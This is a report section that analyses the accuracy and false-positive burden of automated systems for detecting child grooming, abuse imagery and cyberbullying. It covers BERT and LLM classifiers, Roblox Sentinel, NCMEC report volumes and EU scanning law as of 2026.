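Vogt and colleagues wanted to measure whether a system could warn of grooming while the chat was still going on. In their version of the task, the system either warns or keeps waiting after every new message. A warning is final, but the system never classifies a chat as safe, because the next message could show signs of grooming. For test data, they combined 497 complete Perverted Justice chats with harmless fragments from the PAN competition. About 10% of the fragments in the combined dataset are grooming.

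Their software uses BERT, a language model from Google, to classify the latest stretch of messages each time a new one arrives. It warns only when enough of its recent classifications indicate grooming, so a single odd passage doesn't trigger a warning.

The score for early detection combines F1 with speed. If a system warns after *l* messages, it receives this penalty:

penalty(*l*) = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1))) − 1

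The penalty is zero for a warning immediately after the first message and approaches one as the warning gets later, at a rate set by the constant *p*. Speed is one minus the median penalty over the grooming chats that the system caught. The final score, F-latency, is F1 multiplied by speed.

The value of *p* greatly affects the score. By convention, researchers choose it so that the penalty is 0.5 at the median length of a chat, which here was 1,055 messages. Vogt and colleagues thought that was far too late and used 90 messages instead. With their setting, a medium-sized BERT model whose median warning came after 18 messages scored 0.81, and a larger one that took 54 messages scored 0.67, though their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.88. Under the conventional setting, their speeds would be about 0.99 and 0.97, and the gap between their scores would nearly disappear.

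F-latency also leaves out a large source of false alarms. It combines speed measured on complete grooming chats with an F1 score measured on fragments, and the harmless fragments average only 36 messages. In real use, the system would check a harmless chat after every message for as long as it lasted, and each check could raise a false flag, as with the students who sent a hundred messages a week. Vogt and colleagues had no complete harmless chats, so they couldn't measure this, and they say their models are not ready for real use.

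*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) proposes training the system on labels for individual turns instead of whole chats, because a label for a whole chat doesn't show which messages are dangerous.

### Raising the threshold to protect innocent people

Chehbouni and colleagues used the same data and score to test federated learning, which leaves private messages on users' phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own messages and sends only the model changes to a central server, which merges them. The team simulated this with 10,000 phones and compared the resulting model with one trained centrally.

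One team that built a system to detect grooming in online chats worried about false accusations. The system is most likely to make mistakes on sexual or intimate conversations, which could put sex workers, LGBTQ+ people and people who date online under suspicion. The team therefore raised each model's threshold until the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless chat fragments.

| Model and threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 | Speed | F-latency |
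|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, original | 3% | 85% | 79% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Federated, raised | 1% | 78% | 89% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Central, original | 7% | 95% | 62% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Central, raised | 1% | 83% | 88% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Raising the threshold improved F1 for both models, but it delayed warnings and lowered F-latency. Choosing the central model's threshold by F-latency would mean using the version that flags seven times as many innocent people.

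The PPVs in the table are high because 11% of the test fragments were grooming. If the federated model's error rates held for a million chats, 100 of which were grooming, it would find 85 of them at the original threshold and wrongly flag about 30,000 other chats. At the raised threshold, it would find 78 and wrongly flag about 10,000. PPV would rise from 0.3% to 0.8%, but the model would miss seven more cases. The results at the raised threshold may also be optimistic, because the team chose that threshold on the test data.

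In the proposed design, the warning goes to the child, who decides whether to carry on or report the other person. Chehbouni and colleagues admit that this is a weak point, because victims often trust their abuser. Alerting a parent or social worker could lead to more reports but would expose the child's private messages. The researchers say police should never use such a system directly.

### Microsoft's 88%

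Microsoft developed a grooming detector, Project Artemis, with the child-protection organisation Thorn and the companies Roblox, Kik and The Meet Group, and made it free for other services. Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes software that combines features of a conversation with account information to produce a risk score. A factsheet from the children's charity Terre des Hommes gives the detector "an accuracy rate of 88%, before human review", a figure it attributes to the European Commission.

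The origin of the 88% figure is unclear. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation 2021/1232* (2023) covers what companies reported under a temporary EU law that lets them scan messages for child abuse. Five companies, including Microsoft, submitted data, but none of it covered detecting grooming in text. Microsoft has removed the content of its original announcement as out of date. The figure therefore circulates without the details needed to interpret it, such as the language of the chats, the size of the test and the share of chats that were grooming.

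It could mean that the detector correctly classifies 88% of grooming chats and 88% of harmless ones. The table shows what would then happen in a million chats.

| Share of chats that are grooming | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in a balanced test | 440,000 | 60,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | 119,988 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9 | 119,999 | 0.007% |

Reviewers would read about 1,360 flagged chats for each real case at the middle rate and about 13,600 at the lowest.

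It could also mean that 88% of the flagged chats really were grooming, which would make it PPV. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) uses "accuracy" in this sense for Yubo, a social app whose moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags for grooming. The next sentence cites research in which machine learning reached 92% accuracy, but that figure is the share of all predictions that were correct, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

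If the 88% is a PPV, the detector would need a very low false positive rate. If one chat in 10,000 involved grooming and the detector caught 88% of those, it could wrongly flag only 12 harmless chats in a million, about 800 times fewer than in Chehbouni and colleagues' stricter setting. A detector could reach that rate by flagging only the most blatant chats, but then its sensitivity would be far below 88%. Alternatively, Microsoft may have measured the 88% on chats that were already under suspicion. Either way, the figure would not carry over to other services. With the same error rates and one grooming chat in 100,000, PPV would be 42%.

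Yubo's numbers are more informative because they come from real use, but they depend on its moderators' decisions. Yubo counts a flag as an error if moderators took no action, which was the case for 20% of flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Moderators might act on a chat that breaks some other rule, so the share of flags that were grooming could be lower than the share they acted on. Over the same period, Yubo's count of cases in which someone solicited or exploited a child fell from 6,780 to 3,742. There may have been less grooming, or Yubo may have raised its threshold, which would produce fewer errors and more missed cases. Yubo's figures don't show how many cases it missed.

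EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service, judged grooming detection to be of "substantially lower accuracy" than the detection of known abuse images.

### Roblox Sentinel

In August 2025, Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, had more than 111 million daily users, who sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Since late 2024 it has used a system called Sentinel to look for early signs of grooming, and in August 2025 it made the system open source. Roblox (2025) describes how Sentinel works.

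Sentinel compares messages with two collections of examples. One contains ordinary chat from users with long, clean records on the platform, so it includes Roblox players' slang. The other contains about 13,000 excerpts from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. Sentinel converts each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures which collection it is closer to. It discards messages that clearly resemble neither.

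A single message can't trigger a review. Sentinel tracks each user's scores over time and measures their skewness, which here means whether a small group of high-risk scores stands out from the rest. Most of a predator's messages are harmless, so an average would hide the few high-risk scores. Sentinel also corrects for how much a person writes, so that talkative users aren't rated as riskier merely because more of their messages match by chance.

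Sentinel's approach suits a rare problem. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) explains that ordinary classifiers struggle when they have few examples of what they are looking for, whereas Sentinel can work with a small collection. Sentinel also judges users by their pattern over time, which avoids the problem in the earlier school example, where any single message could cause a false flag.

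Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the users that Sentinel flags. Their decisions update the system's examples, so it can follow changes in how offenders write. ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools, says that version 2.0 also shows reviewers what led to a flag and lets other platforms test Sentinel on their own labelled data. Seeing the reasons for a flag should help reviewers disagree with it.

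Roblox says Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025. At the August message volume, that is one report for every 920 million messages. If each reported case involved 2,000 messages, about the length of the Perverted Justice chats, then one message in 460,000 belonged to a reported case. If Roblox reported only one real case in twenty, the share would be one in 23,000, which lies between the two low rates in the Microsoft table. On either estimate, PAN's 3% was far too high for a platform like Roblox.

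Roblox has not said how many users Sentinel flagged to produce those 1,200 reports, so nobody outside the company can calculate its PPV. Analysts handled about 66 flags a day if one in ten led to a report, and about 6,600 if one in a thousand did. In the code's documentation, Roblox (2025) describes Sentinel's output as candidates for investigation and says it puts recall before precision, so many of its flags are probably false alarms by design. That is reasonable if trained analysts have time to check every flag and users face no consequences before that check. But analysts who dismiss hundreds of flags for each real case are prone to miss real cases, as radiologists are when cancers are rare.

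Roblox also says that this proactive approach accounted for 35% of the cases it detected in those six months, often before anyone had reported abuse. The 35% can't show Sentinel's sensitivity because the total leaves out cases that nobody detected. Roblox could estimate sensitivity better by checking what share of user-reported cases Sentinel had already flagged. Roblox released the code while facing lawsuits over child safety, including one in Iowa alleging that a 13-year-old girl was introduced to an adult predator on the platform (The Star, *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*, 2025).

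### Large language models

A large language model can take in a long conversation and its context, which should help it detect grooming. Recent tests on related problems give some idea of how well this might work.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could step in during a scam, another crime in which someone builds trust over many messages. The models read 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones turn by turn. The last column of the table shows what PPV would be if one conversation in 10,000 were a scam.

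| Model | Scams interrupted, of 240 | Legitimate chats interrupted, of 60 | PPV in the test | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 12 | 92% | 0.03% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 1 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 19 | 75% | 0.008% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | – | – |

GPT-4o interrupted the most scams, but GPT-4.1-mini was far better at telling scams from legitimate chats. Llama was more likely to interrupt a legitimate chat than a scam, but its PPV in the test was still fairly high because four in five of the conversations were scams. The test included only 60 legitimate chats, so GPT-4.1-mini's actual false positive rate could be as high as 5%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the latest ones may do considerably better.

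Filters can also miss harmful conversations. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested existing safety filters on young people's conversations with AI systems and found that the filters rarely flagged safe content but often missed risks that were specific to young people or depended on context. A model trained on examples of such conversations did better. Grooming also depends on context, so a general-purpose filter that seldom gives false alarms may be missing most of it.

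Cost is another obstacle on large platforms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested a cascade, in which a cheap model checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a language model. The cascade looked for signs of psychological risk in chatbots' replies to real users. PPV was 66% for a simple model alone, 88% for the language model alone and 97% for the cascade, which cut the number of calls to the language model by about 97%. On Roblox, the same reduction would still leave about 177 million messages a day for the language model. The researchers checked only the replies their systems flagged, so they couldn't estimate sensitivity or how many real cases the cheap model discarded.

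## Automated reports of child sexual abuse sent to police

Roblox's 1,200 reports in half a year were a tiny part of what investigators receive. In 2025 companies and members of the public sent 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), or about 58,000 a day, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 99% came from companies, many of which use software to find abuse material. Like a school counsellor, the police officers who get these reports have a queue of alerts to work through, but each report may name a suspect.

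### From a platform to a police unit

US law requires a company to report child sexual abuse material once it knows of it, but doesn't require the company to look for it. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to online enticement, which includes grooming, and to child sex trafficking. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much, so it has good reason to report an image even when it is unsure whether the image shows abuse.

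Reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, may try to locate the victim, and then passes the report to the responsible police force. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States. About 1.9 million concerned a known US state. If these were divided evenly among the country's 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, each would receive about 85 a day, including weekends.

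### Known images and new ones

Companies find most known images by hash matching. Software turns each image into a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have confirmed as abuse. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match cropped or resized ones.

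Matching can't find images that nobody has seen before. To find those, companies use image classifiers, which score pictures much as the grooming detectors score text.

Microsoft's figures show how much this difference matters. According to the European Commission, the company processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 of them, or one in 370,000, as abuse material. The most widely used matching tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has an estimated false positive rate of at most one in 50 billion. Thorn gives a false positive rate of 0.1% for its image classifier at one setting. In the table, each method is assumed to find all 26,000 items.

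| Method | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 1 in 50 billion | 26,000 | fewer than 1 | almost 100% |
| Classifier | 0.1% | 26,000 | 9,600,000 | 0.3% |
| Much stricter classifier | 0.001% | 26,000 | 96,000 | 21% |

The classifier rows somewhat understate PPV because Microsoft's count leaves out new material that nobody found. Even with ten times as much abuse material, PPV in the middle row would be under 3%.

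Thorn also reports 99% precision for its classifier at that setting. Both numbers can be true only if at least 9% of the test images showed abuse, which is more than 30,000 times the share in Microsoft's data.

Even matching produces more errors in practice than would be expected from a rate of one in 50 billion. Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 matches on its European services in 2023. If Google's tools were as precise as PhotoDNA, it would expect 18 accidental matches only after scanning about 900 billion files. More probably, some images on the lists were doubtful to begin with, or the reviewers applied a different standard. Reviewing each image three times reduces such errors but can't eliminate them.

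### Finding the urgent reports

NCMEC sorts reports by how much police can do with them. A "referral" has enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report has too little, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2025 NCMEC made more than 18.8 million referrals and marked more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Together these exceed the total of 21.3 million reports, probably because NCMEC counts a report again for each country that receives it, so they don't give the exact share of reports that police can act on. A referral can still concern a picture that turns out to be legal.

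For more than 10% of companies' reports, over two million, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division alone sent more than 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in data for training AI models, with no usable information about an offender or victim. The matches may well have been correct, but investigators couldn't act on them.

NCMEC names 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports, more than half of them without a location. They include the chatbot company Character Technologies and Lightspeed Systems, whose school monitoring software is discussed earlier in this report. NCMEC says that Amazon's AI division, Grindr and xAI improved their reports early in 2026.

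In 2025, NCMEC escalated only about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. That is close to the base rate of crisis in the imaginary school district, but here the search is among reports that companies have already selected.

In 2024 Stanford University researchers studied why police struggle with this search. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and platform employees, according to Newser's *AI-generated child sex abuse may swamp tip line*. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, calls the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" and credits it with rescuing children, but finds that officers can't accurately choose which reports to investigate first.

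Part of the reason is that platforms often send too little detail, or don't mark a widely shared meme as a meme. Two reports may look alike because each contains one uploaded image, even though one sender is abusing a child at home and the other forwarded the picture in disgust. An officer may not be able to tell them apart until after getting a warrant and searching a house. NCMEC was also slow to build tools for sorting reports.

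In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that no Google employee had looked at. If a company reports a hash match without a person viewing the file, NCMEC may not open it and officers may have to apply for a warrant to see what it is. Reports from hash matching, the most accurate kind of detection, can therefore be slow to assess.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements made within about three months of the study. The REPORT Act clarified the liability of cloud companies that provide services to NCMEC, as the researchers had recommended. NCMEC now gives police a case management tool, built with support from Meta and the US Justice Department, that lets them sort their own queues. NCMEC also recognises files it has already labelled, so its staff can concentrate on new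 ones. This helps a great deal because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

The same law has also made the queue longer. Reports of online enticement rose 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million, partly because companies now have to send them. About 800 of these reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child.

### Complaints from investigators in 2026

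In early 2026, officers from the US task forces told the *Guardian* that Meta's automated moderation was sending them large numbers of useless tips. One officer, testifying in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, called many of them "junk". Meta replied that it has long helped police prosecute offenders and that it labels its reports so that urgent ones stand out.

NCMEC's figures support the general complaint better than the specific one about Meta, which is not among the 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked a location. But a report can include a name, a location and an image and still describe nothing criminal. Neither NCMEC nor the officers give a figure for such reports, and the testimony came from a witness in a case against Meta. Without a count of Meta's tips by outcome, outsiders can't tell whether the officers are seeing a large share of bad reports or an ordinary share of a very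 large number.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, over reports that lack essential details, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*.

### Reports with no crime in them

Police in several European countries have counted how many reports lead nowhere, and privacy campaigners often cite the results as error rates.

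| Country | Reports | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Not given with the figure | About 80% not relevant to criminal law |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 48% not relevant under German law |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% confirmed as abuse material, 11% found not to be |

The German figure comes from the Federal Criminal Police Office, and the Irish figures come from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained them from the police. The Swiss figure, from the federal police, usually appears without a year or a breakdown, so it deserves the least weight.

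The three countries' error rates can't be ranked because the countries counted different things. Ireland's rate was 80%, the same as Switzerland's, if every report that police did not confirm as abuse material counts as an error, but 11% if only reports that police found not to be abuse material count. Police neither confirmed nor ruled out abuse material in the remaining reports, about two-thirds of the Irish total.

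A report can be irrelevant to the police even when the software has correctly identified a sexual image of a minor. If a 16-year-old sends her 16-year-old boyfriend a sexual photograph of herself, a US company that finds the image has to report it. A German prosecutor may find no offence, because German law exempts some images that teenagers make by consent and keep for their own use. Sweden told the European Commission that some reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

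A tally of criminal cases can also count a false alarm as a correct flag. For example, a classifier may mistake a 19-year-old for a child, and police may open a case anyway because the sender shared the picture without her consent.

Germany's 48% is therefore only a rough upper limit on the share of reports in which detection went wrong, and the true share could be far lower. Ireland's 11% is closer to a measure of detection errors. To measure the error rate properly, someone would have to check a sample of reports, separately from the legal assessment, to see whether the image or chat was what the company said it was.

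The distinction makes no difference to the police workload. German officers received about 270 irrelevant reports a day in 2024 and had to open each one to find out it was irrelevant. The distinction doesn't protect the people reported either. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police had kept files on people they had already cleared.

### Reports that wait

The number of reports reaching Danish police rose 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases they opened fell 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. Officers may have been overloaded, or the extra reports may have been weaker or repeats of earlier ones. Swedish police clearly had a backlog, and in 2023 they ran a national operation to deal with reports they had never prioritised, some dating from 2018.

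Hospital staff who are tired of alarms respond late by minutes. A child in one of those Swedish reports could have waited five years.

### What Europe's reviews could establish

Scanning private messages normally breaks EU privacy law. Since 2021, a temporary exception has let companies scan voluntarily if they publish their error rates. The European Commission has reviewed the results twice, in 2023 and in November 2025. The table shows the error rates that five companies reported for the second review.

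| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A hash match that its reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | An item or account it restored after an appeal | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| LinkedIn | An account it restored, as a share of appeals | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Yubo | A flag on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| Microsoft | Too little data to calculate a rate | – | – |

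Meta's reversal rate is low partly because few people appealed. In 2023 it acted on 3.6 million items, users appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 11,600. That is 0.32% of all the items but 4.6% of the appealed decisions. In the lower figure, every decision that wasn't appealed counts as correct, even if the user was afraid of the accusation or didn't know how to appeal. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may lie between the two.

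Google's published error rate covers mistakes that its reviewers caught before the company acted, but not mistakes that the reviewers made. In 2024 Google reported 503 accounts in the EU for sending abuse material, and it reinstated 19 accounts after appeals. Some of the 19 may have been suspended in an earlier year. If none were, nearly 4% of the reported accounts were wrongly reported, or at least wrongly closed, which is seven times the published error rate.

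The law required companies to give separate rates for each technology, but none did, and none estimated how much abuse its software missed. The Commission couldn't connect reports to convictions. It inferred that voluntary scanning had helped identify a significant number of children, and mentions thousands. But 86% of the 22,473 children in the 2024 total are in Germany, whose figure includes cases with no link to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and found six that year from about 18,000 reports. Sweden found 118 children from about 24,000. Police might not otherwise have found these children, and the numbers are probably incomplete.

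The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but added that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, called it reckless to make the rules permanent on that basis (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*). He is right that missing data isn't evidence that the scanning is proportionate. Without that data, critics also can't show that most reports are false.

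### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some with his phone, which copied them to Google's cloud. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the infection cleared up. Two days after he took the pictures, Google disabled his account over "harmful content". Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

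The photographs were new, so matching against known images could not have found them. Google's classifier flagged them, a reviewer agreed, and the company reported Mark. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and, because Google was also his phone provider, his phone number. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal.

San Francisco police obtained the contents of Mark's account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to reach him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021, ten months after he took the photographs. He asked Google again after the police had cleared him, but the company still refused to restore the account. Hill found a second father, in Texas, who had been through nearly the same thing in February 2021, the month Mark took his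 photographs.

Google said it follows US law in deciding what counts as abuse material. It said its reviewers had training from paediatricians and had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs, and that it stood by its decisions. A reviewer who sees only a close-up of a child's genitals doesn't know about the nurse's request, and abusers could easily claim a medical reason. Both are reasons to ask for the medical record, which Mark had and Google could have checked.

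Google's error rate for Europe would not have counted this case as an error even if it had covered classifiers, because the reviewer confirmed the flag. The police decision is a better reference standard, but it changed nothing at Google. If companies don't learn which of their reports police dismiss, or don't act on that information, their classifiers and reviewers can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

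### The law in December 2026

Europe's temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026 after governments and the European Parliament could not agree on an extension. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). An earlier legal gap, which began in December 2020, cut reports about EU countries by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

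In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. The exception does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted communication, which only the sender and recipient can read. A person must now confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them, but companies can report matches with known images without this check. The rule requires human review where false flags are most common, though a person had also reviewed Mark's case.

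Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of specific users, and only with prior approval.

Each of the Parliament's limits would raise PPV. Limiting scans to known images allows companies to use matching, and limiting them to suspects raises the base rate. If one file in a hundred on suspects' accounts showed abuse, even a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would be right about 90% of the files it flagged. But companies would no longer find offenders whom nobody suspects, and suspicion often begins with a company's report.

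Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but six days earlier they still disagreed on important points (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). If they fail, the July regulation stays in force. Within six months of its start, companies that rely on it must publish error figures for each technology on a standard form. Companies were asked for the same breakdown under the old regulation, but none supplied it.

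## Detecting bullying in messages and comments

A teacher who opens a flagged insult often can't tell whether it is bullying, because that depends on how the two pupils have treated each other before. Police officers who open a report of abuse material, by contrast, can usually tell from the picture whether the report is correct. Bullying also has no equivalent of the hospital and death records that researchers can use to test suicide predictions. In nearly every study, the reference standard is the opinion of someone who read the post.

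### What counts as bullying

The psychologist Dan Olweus defined schoolyard bullying by repetition, an intention to harm, and an imbalance of power. All three are hard to see online. In *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text*, Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) note that a written message lacks tone of voice and facial expression, and that power may come from anonymity rather than size or age. One humiliating post can also cause lasting distress if many people share it, so researchers disagree about whether online bullying has to be repeated. Partly for this reason, surveys give very different rates. Van Hee and colleagues cite one in which 11% of Flemish secondary pupils had been bullied online in six months, and another in which 72% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had encountered online bullying in a year.

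In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) reviewed the definitions of bullying behind existing datasets. They found five criteria in use (aggressive language, repetition, harmful intent, visibility to peers and unequal power), but no dataset applied all five. In most studies, annotators labelled single messages without seeing the conversation.

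Ziems and colleagues then had people judge tweets on all five criteria. They started with 280,301 English tweets that mentioned another user, of which an existing classifier flagged 9,803 as aggressive. Three annotators read each flagged tweet that was still online, along with its thread. They saw harmful intent in 16% of the tweets, repetition in 7%, and bullying in 0.7%, or about 39 of 5,537. If the tweets that had disappeared were similar, and the classifier missed no bullying, about one tweet in 4,000 was bullying. The true rate was probably higher, since the missing tweets may have been the worst.

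Annotators also disagree with each other. Researchers measure this with kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The Instagram row comes from an earlier study that Ziems and colleagues list.

| Posts | Number | Labelled as bullying | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm, English (Van Hee and colleagues) | 113,698 | 4.7% | 0.59 |
| Ask.fm, Dutch (Van Hee and colleagues) | 78,387 | 6.5% | 0.69 |
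| Instagram posts with their comments | 1,954 | 29% | 0.50 |
| Aggressive tweets (Ziems and colleagues) | 5,537 | 0.7% | 0.18 |

(Van Hee and colleagues print 6.97% for Dutch, but their counts come to 6.5%.)

If 4.7% of posts are bullying, a kappa of 0.59 means that a second annotator would agree with only about 61% of the first one's bullying labels. For the tweets, the figure is about 19%. Software that copied one trained linguist perfectly would therefore have a PPV of about 61% when judged by another. Van Hee and colleagues measured agreement on a subset of their posts, so the exact value of the 61% figure depends on how much bullying that subset contained. Agreement was worst on the less obvious forms. For defamation, such as spreading someone's secrets, kappa was 0.15 in English and zero in Dutch.

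### Scores on single posts

Van Hee and colleagues collected posts from Ask.fm, a site where people ask one another questions, often anonymously. Unlike many researchers, they didn't search for insulting words, so the share of bullying in their data is closer to what a moderator would see. They trained a classifier on 90% of the posts and tested it on the rest. The best F1 scores were 0.64 in English and 0.61 in Dutch during development, and 0.64 and 0.59 on the held-out posts.

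In English, the classifier found 57% of the bullying posts and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others, which gave a PPV of 74%. A list of swear words found 79% of the bullying posts but flagged more than a third of the harmless ones, so its PPV was 10%.

The 74% PPV is easy to misread, because the researchers also counted posts by victims and bystanders as signs of bullying. That makes sense if the aim is to send an adult to look at the conversation. But the error rates for each group imply that about 93 of the 278 correct flags were on posts by victims or people defending them. If a school took each flag to mean that the writer was a bully, PPV would be about 49%, and many of the pupils it wrongly accused would be the ones being bullied. Software for detecting grooming had a similar problem when it flagged both people in a chat.

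### Moving to another platform

Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, from sites including Twitter, Myspace and YouTube. They reported a 15% to 30% loss in F1 for the best models, but some losses were much larger. A classifier trained on Ask.fm scored 0.56 there and averaged 0.35 elsewhere. One trained on Myspace fell from 0.94 to 0.20.

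They also trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic, with no bullying data. It averaged 0.39 on the bullying datasets, better than any classifier trained on just one of them. This suggests that the bullying labelled in these datasets is mostly open aggression. A classifier trained on all the bullying datasets together averaged 0.56, but its training data included examples from every site it was tested on, so that score doesn't show how well it would do on a new site.

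Bullying happens over time, so grouping posts to provide more context should help detection, but grouping also raises the share of positive examples, which can raise F1 by itself. When Emmery and colleagues grouped posts from Formspring, another question site, into batches of five, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76, while the share of positive examples rose from 8% to 43%. If precision and recall were equal to begin with, the higher share alone would lift F1 to about 0.60, so perhaps half of the improvement has nothing to do with context. Grouping Ask.fm posts by profile raised the share from 5% to 22%, which should have lifted F1 from 0.56 to about 0.68, but it reached only 0.58.

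### Large language models

In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three language models 5,080 YouTube comments and no training examples. The comments came from four videos, chosen because more than 20% of the comments in a first sample were abusive. Two reviewers had labelled 26% of the 5,080 comments as harmful. If they agreed on 91% of comments, as the paper says, kappa would be about 0.77, not the reported 0.83.

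The next table shows what PPV would be with other shares of bullying if sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same. The last row is for Van Hee and colleagues' English classifier, whose test set had about 4% bullying.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV in the study | PPV if half are bullying | PPV at 5% | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 3.8% | 89% | 96% | 54% | 18% |
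| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 9.5% | 77% | 90% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 2.2% | 92% | 97% | 63% | 25% |
| Ask.fm classifier | 57% | 0.9% | 74% | 98% | 77% | 39% |

On a test set where half the examples are bullying, all four systems look excellent and the differences seem small. If only 1% of comments were bullying, GPT-4.1 would flag 462 of every 10,000, and 84 of those flags would be correct. The Ask.fm classifier is the oldest and simplest, but its flags would be correct most often because it flags so few harmless posts. However, it would miss 43% of the bullying.

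The comparison is rough because the language models were tested on harder harmless comments, taken from videos where people were already fighting. The models are also older, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes. Muminovic asked the models about "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" in one comment at a time, so the study measured detection of abuse more than of bullying.

Other recent studies provide even less information about false alarms. In *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025), the best model given no examples had an accuracy of 76% and an F1 of 0.78. F1 can exceed accuracy only if the correct bullying labels outnumber the correct harmless ones, which wouldn't happen on an ordinary platform. Real conversations between children are hard to obtain, so some researchers use invented ones. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026)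 compared conversations written by language models with ones in which teenagers had played bullies, victims and supporters. GPT toned down the abuse and Grok exaggerated it. The models were told to include bullying in every conversation, so researchers using such data would have to add harmless conversations from another source to measure a false positive rate.

### A random sample from Roblox

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) comes closest to a realistic test among recent studies. Kaushik and Hasan recorded public chat in four popular games and randomly sampled 2,000 conversations of 50 lines each. Annotators labelled about 15% of the English conversations as unsafe, a category that included grooming, sexual content, threats and swearing as well as bullying.

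The best of four locally run language models, gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe conversations, and 32% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe (its PPV). It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with 85% for a system that never flagged anything.

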